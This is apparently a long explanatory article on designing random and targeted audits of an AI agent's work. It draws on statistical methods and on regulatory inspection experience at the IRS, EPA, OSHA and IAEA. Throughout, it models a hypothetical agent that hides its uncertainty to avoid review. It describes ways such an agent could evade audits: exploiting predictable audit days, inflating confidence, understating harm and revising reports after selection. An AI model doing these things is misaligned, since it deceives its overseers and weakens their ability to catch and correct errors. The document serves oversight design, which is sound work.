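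The rule follows from the detection formula. With perfect reviewers, the upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n checks would have a 5% chance of finding no errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so np is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n. If reviewers notice only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), which is 1.25% for 300 checks when d is 0.8.

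An error rate of 1% would mean 90 errors in the honest agent's 9,000 unflagged steps. The agent actually makes 50, and about 19% of samples of 300 steps would miss them all, so a clean sample doesn't rule out quite a lot of errors. It is much stronger evidence against the 180 errors of the agent that suppresses its uncertainty, because less than 1% of samples would miss all of those.

The rule works badly for very small samples. In Khurdi's example of no cases in five, the rule gives an upper limit of 60%, but the exact formula gives 45%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for samples of more than 30.

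The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes how regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that didn't appear in trials, and warns that this can make such effects seem more common than they are. The same practice would assign a 1% rate to a kind of agent error that never appeared in 300 checks, but only 0.33% to one that appeared once.

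A supervisor deciding how much to spend on review needs a realistic estimate as well as a cautious limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends combining the sample with prior knowledge, because cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Earlier audits of the same agent on similar work could provide that knowledge. But if the agent has just started to hide its doubts, those audits will make the new estimate too low.

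*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if a large enough sample contains no positive tests, officials can conclude with a stated level of confidence that an animal disease is rarer than some threshold. But a single positive test doesn't allow them to conclude that the disease is more common than the threshold. A supervisor who finds one error should likewise check more steps before deciding that the error rate is too high.

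A clean sample covers only the population it came from. The PCAOB advises auditors to use a method that can select items from the whole period under audit. A clean sample of an agent's confident steps from October is weak evidence about November if the developer has since updated the model or users have given it a new kind of work.

### Giving costly steps a higher chance of selection

Simple random sampling gives a misspelled comment and a wrong payment the same chance of being checked. Auditors can avoid this with monetary-unit sampling, in which they select individual dollars instead of invoices and check the whole invoice containing each one. An invoice for $10,000 is ten times as likely to be checked as one for $1,000. IAASA notes that this method directs work towards larger items and can reduce the number of checks.

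A supervisor could do the same by estimating how much damage each step could cause. Suppose 8,750 of the honest agent's 9,000 unflagged steps could each cause $10 of damage and the other 250 could each cause $250, for a total of $150,000. To select 300 steps, the supervisor lists the amounts one after another, picks a random dollar in the first $500, and selects the steps that contain that dollar and every 500th dollar after it.

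| | Possible damage | Chance of a check, simple random sample | Chance of a check, weighted by damage | Expected checks, weighted by damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,750 ordinary steps | $10 each | 3.3% | 2% | 175 |
| 250 costly steps | $250 each | 3.3% | 50% | 125 |

The supervisor makes 300 checks either way, but each costly step is now fifteen times as likely to be checked. A step that could cause $500 or more of damage would always be checked, because it would contain at least one selected dollar.

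The conclusion also changes from a number of errors to an amount of money. If none of the selected steps is wrong and reviewers miss nothing, then by the rule of three, undetected errors could do at most about $1,500 of damage (1% of $150,000). To estimate the number of errors instead, the supervisor has to weight each error by its step's chance of selection.

Weighting by damage also changes the agent's incentives. With the values used earlier (the agent loses 1 for a review and 100 for a penalty, and d is 0.8), a 50% audit rate gives it a reason to flag a high-damage step when it sees more than a 2.5% chance of an error. At a 2% audit rate, it flags an ordinary step only when that chance is above 62.5%. These checks still count as random audits because the agent's reported confidence doesn't affect which steps are selected.

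The harm a step could do is harder to estimate than the value of an invoice, which has an amount printed on it, because the harm depends on the situation. Khurdi rated each tool by how serious its misuse would be and gave each attempt at a task the rating of its most serious change. One agent reassigned 189 customer cases that it should not have touched, but the attempt still got a low rating because reassigning a single case is a minor change. A supervisor using these ratings would probably not have given that work extra attention.

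The agent shouldn't be the one to estimate the damage, since it could avoid audits by making its steps seem harmless. It would be safer to base estimates on facts the agent can't easily change, such as the tool it used, the number of records affected and whether a backup exists. Even then, the estimates will sometimes be far too low. Giving every step a minimum chance of selection would mean that steps that seem harmless could still be audited.

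### Errors that share a cause

One mistake by an agent often leads to others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step but only 3.0% after a correct one. When agents operated a computer through its ordinary interface, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Mistakes later in a run (one complete attempt at a task) were also more likely to result from earlier ones. The share that began a new failure fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

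*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the task was unfinished and an account the agent had renamed still had the wrong name. A sample could include several of those turns, but all would be evidence of the same failure.

If the supervisor picks steps at random from the whole batch, the chance of finding an error is the same whether the errors are clustered or spread out. Clustering matters a great deal if the supervisor reads whole runs instead, which is tempting because a step is easier to judge in context. Suppose the 9,800 unflagged steps come from 100 runs of 98 steps, and all 180 errors are in two of the runs. Checking 300 steps picked at random would find an error more than 99% of the time, but reading three complete runs (294 steps) would reach a bad run only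 about 6% of the time.

IAASA warns auditors that a block of adjacent items in a company's records is rarely a suitable sample for drawing conclusions about the rest, because adjacent items tend to be alike. A supervisor checking an AI agent's work can still let reviewers read the surrounding steps for context, as long as the step they judge is chosen at random.

Clusters also limit what an audit can reveal about future work. Even a supervisor who checked all 9,800 steps would have seen only 100 runs, two of them bad. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad runs goes from about 0.2% to 7%, so the next 100 runs could easily contain none or five. More checks within the same runs can't narrow that range, so the supervisor needs to see more runs.

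Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ,

where b is the number of items checked in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. A sample of n items is then worth about n/D independent ones. Stevenson gives the example of an aid project that wants to know how many households still use a donated stove. If households were independent, a survey of about 450 would be precise enough. But neighbours tend to behave alike, and with 75 households in each village and a correlation of 0.2, D is 15.8. The project has to survey 96 villages, or 7,200 households.

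If ρ is 0, D is 1 and every item counts in full. If ρ is 1, D equals b and each cluster counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for test questions that come in groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests, where researchers often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

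The same numbers would apply to a supervisor who checked 25 steps in each of 12 runs. The 300 checks would give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and if they found no errors, the upper limit for the agent's long-term error rate would be about 3.4% instead of 1%. With three checks in each of 100 runs, D would be only 1.2 and the limit 1.2%. Spreading the same number of checks over more runs therefore gives more information, although reviewers may take longer because they have more tasks to understand.

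Runs may also fail for the same reason. A hundred runs with the same faulty instructions could all contain the same error, and so could runs of one task by one model. Across 100 model-task pairings, Khurdi estimated a correlation of about 0.21 in whether runs of the same pairing caused damage. At that correlation, 16 runs of one task give about as much information about the overall rate of damage as four runs of different tasks. Bodkin and colleagues assume that failures are independent, so their 17 audits would be too few if several projects had failed for the same reason, such as one team using the same agent for all of them.

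Errors that share a cause are easier to correct once an auditor has found one of them. IAASA suggests that auditors who notice a common feature among errors, such as a location or time period, may check every item with that feature. If an agent has misread a date format, a supervisor can search for every step that used it and may correct dozens of errors after a single random check. The supervisor should leave these extra errors out of the estimate for the whole batch, because they were found by looking where errors were likely.

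### Harm that a later audit can't undo

Random sampling works well for errors that recur, because each occurrence is another chance to find the problem, but a severe act may happen only once. If an agent deletes a customer's records in a single unflagged step, an audit catches it with probability a × d, where a is the audit rate and d is the chance that a check detects the problem. With a at 5% and d at 80%, that probability is 4%. Checking hundreds of other steps at the same rate doesn't increase it.

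A clean record is also weak evidence that such an act won't happen. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million steps. To lower that limit to one in a million, reviewers would have to check three million steps without finding or missing an error.

Testing the agent before using it has a similar problem. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 simulated business tasks, 2,128 runs in total, and no model caused damage on every run of any task. In the main set of results, 13 pairings of a model and a task produced damage, and a single run of one of these pairings had, on average, an 80% chance of showing no damage. In a smaller set with models not used to develop the tests, the figure was 57.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance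 of seeing the change at least once. The tasks were designed to produce damage some of the time, so these rates don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use.

Even an audit that catches the act may come too late. Khurdi describes two kinds of irreversible act. Some, such as sending a message or deleting a record, can't be undone with the tools available. Others break a rule, and correcting the database doesn't repair that. If an agent makes a change without the required approval, someone can restore the old value, but the agent will still have acted without permission. Khurdi concludes that the check has to happen on every run, just before the change takes effect.

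Financial auditors make a similar exception to sampling. The PCAOB tells them to examine an item individually if they can't justify accepting any sampling risk for it, for instance because one error could exceed the tolerable amount, and then to sample from the rest. The equivalent for an agent is to review every potentially irreversible step before it takes effect, however confident the agent is. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so this might add about 80 reviews per 10,000 steps. With d at 0.8, reviewers would still miss one in five of the harmful steps.

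## Dividing review between flagged steps and random ones

Reviewers of an agent's work have to divide their time among steps that could do serious harm, steps the agent has flagged, and a random sample of the other steps. A combined scheme has a separate rule for each group.

### Three rules, applied in order

The program that routes the agent's work can apply the rules one after another. It first estimates how much harm a step could do, from facts such as the tool in use and the number of records affected. If the harm could be large or irreversible, a reviewer checks the step before it takes effect, however confident the agent is. The program then compares the agent's confidence report with the threshold and sends flagged steps to a reviewer. It randomly sends each remaining step to a reviewer with a known probability, such as 3%. It stores that probability with the reviewer's verdict, because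 any later estimate of hidden errors needs both.

The first rule follows from the threshold for confidence-based review. If a wrong step is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a supervisor should skip the review only when the chance of an error is below 0.01%, and no confidence report is that precise. Reviewing every step with stakes this high is safer, and practical as long as there are few of them.

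The second rule corrects the most errors for the effort, at least while the agent is honest. About 45 of 300 steps that the honest agent flags are wrong, compared with an average of fewer than two in 300 unflagged steps. The third rule therefore corrects almost nothing and mainly measures what the other two miss. Its deterrent effect is also modest. With the penalties used earlier, a 3% audit rate would make the agent flag only steps that it thinks have more than a 42% chance of being wrong.

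The third rule requires every step to have some chance of review. If the program never selected file edits, for example, the agent could safely hide any doubt about them, and the audits would provide no data on how often its edits were wrong.

### Counting errors when some steps get more scrutiny

Under the combined scheme, reviewers check every flagged step but only a few of the others, so the errors they find are not a fair sample of all errors. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a method that survey statisticians have used since 1952, corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting. It counts each error as 1/π errors, where π is the chance that the step had of being checked:

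estimated total = sum of 1/π over all the errors found.

An error with a 1 in 33 chance of being checked counts as 33 errors if it is checked and as none if it isn't, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever the chances are, as long as the supervisor knows them and none is zero.

Suppose reviewers check all 200 steps flagged by the agent that suppresses its uncertainty and find 20 errors. They also check 300 of its 9,800 unflagged steps at random and find six. Each flagged error counts as one. Each unflagged error had a 300 in 9,800 chance of being found, so it counts as about 33, and the estimated total is

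20 + 6 × 9,800/300 = 20 + 196 = 216.

The agent made 200 errors in 10,000 steps. Without the weights, the supervisor might apply the error rate in the reviews, 26 in 500 or 5.2%, to all the steps and conclude that the agent had made 520 errors.

The estimate is still rough. All of the sampling error comes from the 300 random checks, because reviewers read every flagged step. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

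9,800 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 300) ≈ 79.

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 90 to 440. It extends further above the estimate of 216 than below it because the random sample contained only six errors. One more would have raised the estimate by 33. Halving the standard error would take four times as many random checks.

The formula counts only the errors that reviewers recognise. If they notice 80% of errors, the supervisor should divide 216 by 0.8, which gives 270. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar correction by the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, which estimates statistically how much unpaid tax its examiners overlook in random audits. For 2014 to 2016, this raised the agency's estimate of the tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to the report.

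When a correction nearly doubles the result, its accuracy matters as much as the size of the sample. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether their correction was too large or too small, and that they couldn't test it in the field because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. A supervisor of AI agents can give the same step to two reviewers without telling the second what the first decided. This reveals an error unless both reviewers miss it.

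### Fewer flags and more hidden errors

The honest agent and the one that suppresses its uncertainty both make 200 errors, so a supervisor can't distinguish them by estimating the total. The supervisor has reason to suspect suppression when flags become rarer while the error rate among unflagged steps rises, a pattern that other changes usually don't produce.

| What has changed | Flagged steps | Error rate among unflagged steps | Total errors |
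|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hides more of its doubts | fall | rises | no change |
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | fall | steady or falls | fall |
| The work is harder, and the agent notices | rise | may rise | rise |
| The work is harder, and the agent doesn't notice | no change | rises | rise |
| Reviewers are stricter | no change | rises | seem to rise |

But two innocent changes together can look like suppression. If users start sending work that seems routine but depends on unfamiliar definitions, the agent may flag less and make more mistakes without having any doubts to hide. A supervisor can check for this by giving the agent a fixed set of old tasks again. If it now flags fewer of the same steps and gets just as many wrong, the agent has changed. Reviewers can also re-read an old sample without seeing the earlier verdicts to check whether they have become stricter.

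These tests don't reveal whether the agent has become overconfident out of habit or has learned to avoid review.

The two warning signs also differ in reliability. The program counts every flag, so a fall from 1,000 to 200 can't be a sampling accident, but the error rate is estimated from a small sample. Suppose 300 random checks found two errors last month and six this month. If the true rate had stayed the same, at least six of the eight errors would fall in the second month by chance about 14% of the time. With 1,200 checks a month and counts of eight and 24, the equivalent probability is below 1%. A sudden fall in flags is therefore a good reason to check more steps at random for a while. Das and colleagues proved that reacting to the mix of reports adds nothing to deterrence, but the purpose of the extra checks is to find out what has happened.

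### The case for targeted inspection

Random checks have a poor record of finding and stopping the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more.

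When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year and some as many as ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of regulator and plant behavior and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary for a general audience in Microeconomic Insights, gives two reasons. First, the regulator already visited the worst polluters often, so the extra inspections found many more plants above the legal limit but no more at five or ten times the limit. Second, the regulator punished only extreme violations, so an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if an inspector had come every day. The extra inspections moved some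 plants from just over the limit to just under it but had little other effect.

The second reason is about penalties as much as random selection, and it applies less to AI agents, since a reviewer can correct any error an audit turns up, however small. The first reason still applies to them, so a supervisor who already reviews the riskiest steps should expect random audits to turn up few additional serious errors.

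A study of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also seems to support targeting. OSHA oversees about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2024), one OSHA programme listed workplaces with high injury rates and inspected some of them at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

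The researchers then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. OSHA usually looked at past injuries, but the researchers point out in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is dangerous now.

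The value of reviewing an agent's step depends on how likely the step is to be wrong, how likely a reviewer is to notice the error and how much harm it would do. Suppose one kind of step is wrong 20% of the time but reviewers notice only 30% of the errors, while another is wrong 10% of the time but reviewers notice 90%. Reviewing a hundred steps of each kind would correct about six errors in the first and nine in the second.

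Neither study supports giving up random checks. Johnson and colleagues could calculate better targets only because OSHA had picked some workplaces by chance. If inspectors had chosen them all, the effect of an inspection would have been hard to separate from the reasons for choosing that workplace. In Gujarat, too, random inspections provided the comparison that showed how good the regulator's own choices were. Duflo and colleagues still found that the regulator knew little about how much most plants polluted.

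### Why a list of targets goes out of date

A supervisor who uses past errors to decide what to review collects new data only where they already look. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) model an inspector facing a risk that comes and goes, such as a tax loophole that people discover and the government later closes. People can commit offences only while the risk is present, and the inspector learns about the risk only by catching someone.

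An inspector who weighs only immediate costs and benefits monitors fully after catching someone, then eases off once a clean record has lowered the estimated risk so far that monitoring costs as much as the harm it prevents. From then on, the harm from undetected offences cancels out the savings on monitoring. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores the data and always monitors at the same level.

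An inspector who also values information keeps monitoring beyond what the immediate benefits justify, and does better. In the model, when offenders respond to the inspector, the extra monitoring also reduces offences. The advantage disappears if offenders can see the inspector's records, because they then know when monitoring is light.

An AI supervisor would fall into the same trap by no longer checking database queries after a clean month. If a model update then made the agent worse at writing them, no audit would reveal it. Che and colleagues' result is a strong argument against letting the audit rate for any kind of work fall to zero, but it doesn't establish how many random checks a supervisor needs, because it concerns an inspector who watches one changing risk.

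### Risk scores and random audits at the IRS

The IRS has long run targeted and random audits side by side. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes both. Operational audits aim to recover unpaid tax, and a return is more likely to face one if a scoring system predicts a large correction. Research audits cover a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which examiners check almost line by line. The IRS uses the research audits, not the operational ones, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the scoring system, so the random audits also improve the targeted ones.

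Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them back. GAO reports that the sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 4,000 for most years since 2017. The IRS also changed how it selects returns. For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 by a method that gave every return some chance of selection, then used AI models to pick another 2,500 that seemed likely to need large corrections. IRS officials expect the smaller samples to make their estimates less certain, especially for particular groups. For example, the number of sampled returns claiming a tax credit for low-income workers fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500.

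Targeted audits also need checking. TSCPA's *AI at the IRS*, an article for accountants, notes that the agency already uses AI to identify returns that are likely to break the rules. But the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed three such projects and found that the IRS had no process for showing whether the models were better than earlier methods. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends a plan for measuring this, and the IRS agreed. A supervisor can test a targeting tool by comparing the error rate in the steps the tool selects with the rate in a random sample.

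Henderson and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of audit. Their method is a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs and learns from the results. Each year, a model predicts the correction for every return. The algorithm can automatically select a few returns with the highest predictions. It sorts the rest into groups by predicted correction, picks a group at random, favouring higher-risk groups, and then picks a return at random from that group. Because every choice has a known probability, the method can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. One setting controls how strongly the algorithm favours high-risk returns, and another guarantees each group a minimum chance of being picked.

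The researchers tested their method on IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year to audit from more than 10,000. They ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data. The table compares two settings of their method with three alternatives. "Bias" is how far the estimate of average underpayment was from the truth, averaged over the runs, and "spread" is how much the estimate varied from run to run.

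| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Combined method, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Combined method, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
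| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first four amounts are too close to rank with confidence, but each is more than three times what random audits found. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave estimates that varied little but were wrong, and more audits of the same kind might not have corrected them. Adding some random audits removed more than half of the bias. The combined method was right on average, but its estimates varied much more than those from a random sample because few of its audits fell on low-risk returns and each of those was weighted heavily.

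This was a simulation on past returns, so taxpayers couldn't react to the method. But an agent, or the process that trains it, might learn which steps tend to be flagged for review.

### Using uncertainty to choose random checks

Statisticians have worked on a similar problem for research data. A model predicts the answer for every item, people can check only some of the items, and the researcher wants an accurate average for all of them. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose checking an item with a probability proportional to the model's uncertainty about it. The estimate then combines the predictions with weighted corrections:

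estimated total = sum of all predictions + sum over checked items of (true answer − prediction)/π.

For an agent's steps, the prediction is the chance that a step is wrong, and the true answer is 1 if a reviewer finds an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent that suppresses its uncertainty reports a 0.5% chance of error on each of its 9,800 unflagged steps, which predicts 49 errors in total. At that rate, 300 random checks would find 1.5 errors, but reviewers find six. Multiplying the difference of 4.5 by 9,800/300 gives 147 more errors. Adding these to the 49 gives 196, the same as before, so the agent's false reports don't bias the estimate.

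Predictions make the estimate more precise when they distinguish right steps from wrong ones. In Zrnic and Candès's experiments with opinion polls, census data and proteins, their approach needed fewer checks than conventional methods, in the best cases by 80% or more. When the predictions are poor, its confidence intervals remain valid in large samples but can become very wide.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated approval of a presidential candidate from a survey, using a model trained on so little data that its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. Choosing people by those estimates gave less precise results than choosing them at random. When a model is confident and wrong, its errors are in items that are rarely selected, and each one that is selected has a very large weight in the result.

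The same thing would happen with an agent's confident errors. Suppose a supervisor divides the 9,800 unflagged steps, which contain 180 errors, into a less confident half and a more confident half. The supervisor can divide 300 checks evenly between the halves, or put 200 or 250 of them in the less confident half and the rest in the other. The table gives the standard error of the estimated number of errors for each split.

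| Where the 180 errors are | Even spread | 250 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 in the less confident half | 76 | 65 | 67 |
| 90 in each half | 76 | 102 | 81 |
| 170 in the more confident half | 76 | 128 | 91 |

Dividing review between flagged and random steps keeps most of the gain when confidence is a good guide, and avoids most of the loss when it is useless or misleading. Li and colleagues use earlier data to estimate the best mixture of uncertainty-based and even sampling, with a safety margin in case those estimates are wrong. In large samples, the best mixture is never less precise than either method alone. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) also blends the two, for statistics that compare several items at a time. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn from the data how strongly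 the uncertainty scores should influence which items people check.

None of these methods has to deal with a model that tries to avoid being checked. If reporting higher confidence lowered the chance of an audit, an agent could shield its worst steps by reporting the highest confidence in them. The estimate would still be right on average, because the program would know each step's chance of being audited, but an agent that hid a doubt would be less likely to be caught. As with estimates of damage, a supervisor who wants to vary the audit rate should use signals that the agent doesn't control, such as the verdict of a separate monitor.

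### When reviewers run out of time

Any scheme that sends more steps to people can overload them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm. Once caught, the firm can redesign its conduct slightly, so the regulator has to detect it again. Unless investment in detection passes a threshold, better monitoring may only create more cases while the harm continues. When there aren't enough people to review what the AI flags, the AI's false alarm rate matters as much as its ability to detect violations.

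A calculation with the same 9,800 unflagged steps, 180 of them wrong, shows why. Suppose a monitoring tool marks suspicious steps and reviewers have time to read 300 of them, chosen at random.

| Errors the tool marks | Correct steps it marks by mistake | Total marked | Errors found in 300 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 625 | 69 |
| 95% | 10% | 1,133 | 45 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 385 | 112 |

The tool in the second row marks more of the errors, but reviewers find a third fewer because false alarms take up most of their time. Halving the false alarm rate, as in the third row, helps much more. All three do far better than 300 random checks, which would find between five and six errors on average.

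Overload also changes how people review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue of AI-assisted tasks waiting for reviewers. The average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of reviewers' time already in use. This ratio is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95% of the time, so a modest increase in flags can make the wait almost five times as long. Bartolucci and Vivo show that it is sensible for busy reviewers to check only riskier items and spend less time on each. The errors that escape as a result return to the queue later as extra work.

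Review capacity can also shrink suddenly. The IRS's staff fell by about a quarter between January and May 2025, from roughly 103,000 employees to 77,000, according to TIGTA (2025).

When time is short, reviewers may quietly skip some of the steps selected for random audit. This does more harm than the lost checks alone, because reviewers will probably skip the long and complicated steps, which may contain more errors, and the supervisor will no longer know what chance each step had of being checked. It is better to lower the audit rate in the program, which keeps the weights correct, and to set aside a fixed number of hours for the steps it selects. The agent doesn't have to wait for random audits, so reviewers can do them on a quieter day as long as they check every selected step.

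## Unpredictable selection and the record of random inspections

If the agent can predict which steps the program will select, the results will mislead a supervisor even if reviewers check every one of those steps. Anyone who knows when an inspector is coming can behave well then and badly the rest of the time. Studies of air pollution, fish markets, road building, local government and workplace safety give some idea of how much this matters and what inspections achieve when people can't prepare for them.

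### What has to be unpredictable

Whatever the agent can observe before it acts, the chance that a step will be audited must still equal the audit rate. The audited steps then resemble the unaudited ones on average, so their error rate is a fair estimate for all steps.

Suppose the agent that hides its uncertainty spreads its 10,000 steps evenly over 20 days. The supervisor audits a twentieth of the unflagged steps, either by choosing them at random or by reading all those from a single day. The agent knows in advance which day that is and reports honestly on it.

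Random steps: 9 errors found × 20 = 180 estimated, and 180 made.

One known day: 2.5 errors found × 20 = 50 estimated, and about 174 made.

The agent flags its doubts on the known audit day and leaves only 2.5 confident errors, but it leaves nine on each of the other 19 days. Auditing two known days instead of one would give the same wrong estimate of 50, with a narrower confidence interval.

This kind of bias doesn't require the agent to intend it. If reviewers always read only the first ten steps of a run, they will miss errors that build up later, whatever the agent knows.

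The audit rates can be public, including any higher rates for high-stakes steps. Only the result of the draw for a particular step has to stay hidden until the agent has acted. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the draw afterwards, when the agent can no longer act on the result. If a step needs review before it takes effect, the program can make the draw after the agent proposes the step but before it is carried out.

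### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long checked air quality on days known in advance. It limits the amount of fine particles in the air and uses a large network of monitoring sites to measure whether each county complies. By the agency's 1993 figures, a site costs about $41,000 a year if it takes measurements every day and $21,000 if it takes them every sixth day. Many sites use the cheaper schedule. The EPA publishes the dates before the year begins, partly because a random schedule would be harder to administer.

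Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite to check the air on the other five days. The satellite passes over every day and records how much airborne particles dim the sunlight. The main comparison covers 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

| Sites | How much higher pollution was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| The same sites, after a month above the annual limit | over 7% |
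| Monitored every third day | under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day | no difference detected |
| Monitored every sixth day, after the monitor closed | no difference detected |

For the last two rows, Zou applied the six-day calendar to places where it no longer mattered or never had. Those places showed no gap, so the weather or the working week is unlikely to explain the gap elsewhere. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. People there had evidently been cutting pollution on monitored days because it was being measured, rather than moving it to other days.

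Local governments probably contributed to this, because whole counties face penalties for breaking the limit. Zou examined 6,232 air-quality warnings in which cities and metropolitan areas asked residents to drive less or use less energy. These warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 warnings, so it suggests coordination but doesn't fully explain the gap.

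The average gap of 1.6% was about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but the gap was largest in counties in danger of breaking the limit, where an error could change the verdict. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county's true level were 15.5 and its measurements were 7% too low, it would record 14.4 and pass. This is a rough illustration, since the satellite measures a whole column of air and the limit applies to a three-year average. An average over all of an AI agent's work could also hide a much larger bias in the work where it has most reason to avoid review.

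The inspected party may also be able to switch the measurement off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved suspiciously. Choosing records at random can't correct for records that are missing because of what they would have shown, so an AI agent should have no control over its own logs.

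### Predictable and unpredictable visits compared

Every site in Zou's study had a predictable schedule, so the results can't show how much better a random one would have worked. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, made that comparison in a randomised trial in Chile. They arranged audits of vendors who were selling fish illegally and varied how predictable and how frequent the visits were. Mystery shoppers tracked the vendors daily, so the measure of illegal sales didn't depend on what the inspectors saw.

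Visits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule and, more surprisingly, when they were frequent. According to *Slippery Fish*, the Cato Institute's summary of the trial, the researchers had hoped that more frequent visits would stop vendors from moving their sales to other days or nearby markets. Instead, the vendors learned the inspectors' routines sooner and did more to hide and freeze their hake.

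This seems to conflict with the American evidence, where the gap almost vanished at sites monitored every third day. The results probably differ because American cities could read the monitoring dates in a published calendar, so a shorter cycle only meant that they would have to hold pollution down twice as often. The Chilean vendors had to work out the routine from experience, and they learned something from each visit.

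If every selection is a separate random draw, no number of past selections helps anyone predict the next. A supervisor who makes the draws properly can therefore audit more often without making audits easier to predict. But the vendors learned what inspectors looked for as well as when they came, and freezing the fish protects a vendor from surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. Random timing doesn't prevent this, so inspectors also have to vary what they check.

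### Surprise in nuclear safeguards and financial audits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It inspects plants whose owners need time to prepare for visitors. Its model agreement with member states, from the early 1970s, normally requires advance notice of an inspection, but also lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The agency tells the state about its general programme, including roughly when to expect inspections, but not the exact dates.

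Short-notice random inspections apply this idea to plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Material moves through such a plant all year, and a scheduled inspection can verify only what is there at the time. Under the short-notice scheme, the operator declares shipments and receipts as they happen, in a sealed or electronic "mailbox", and keeps the material available for a set period. Inspectors arrive at random and compare the declarations with what they find. Because the operator makes each declaration without knowing whether anyone will check it, the inspectors can draw conclusions about declarations they never tested.

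In a random audit, the order of events matters as much as the surprise. A supervisor of an AI agent can store the agent's confidence reports before randomly selecting which ones to audit, and refuse any later changes. Otherwise the agent could lower its stated confidence after learning that it would be audited, and the audit would measure the corrected report instead of the original.

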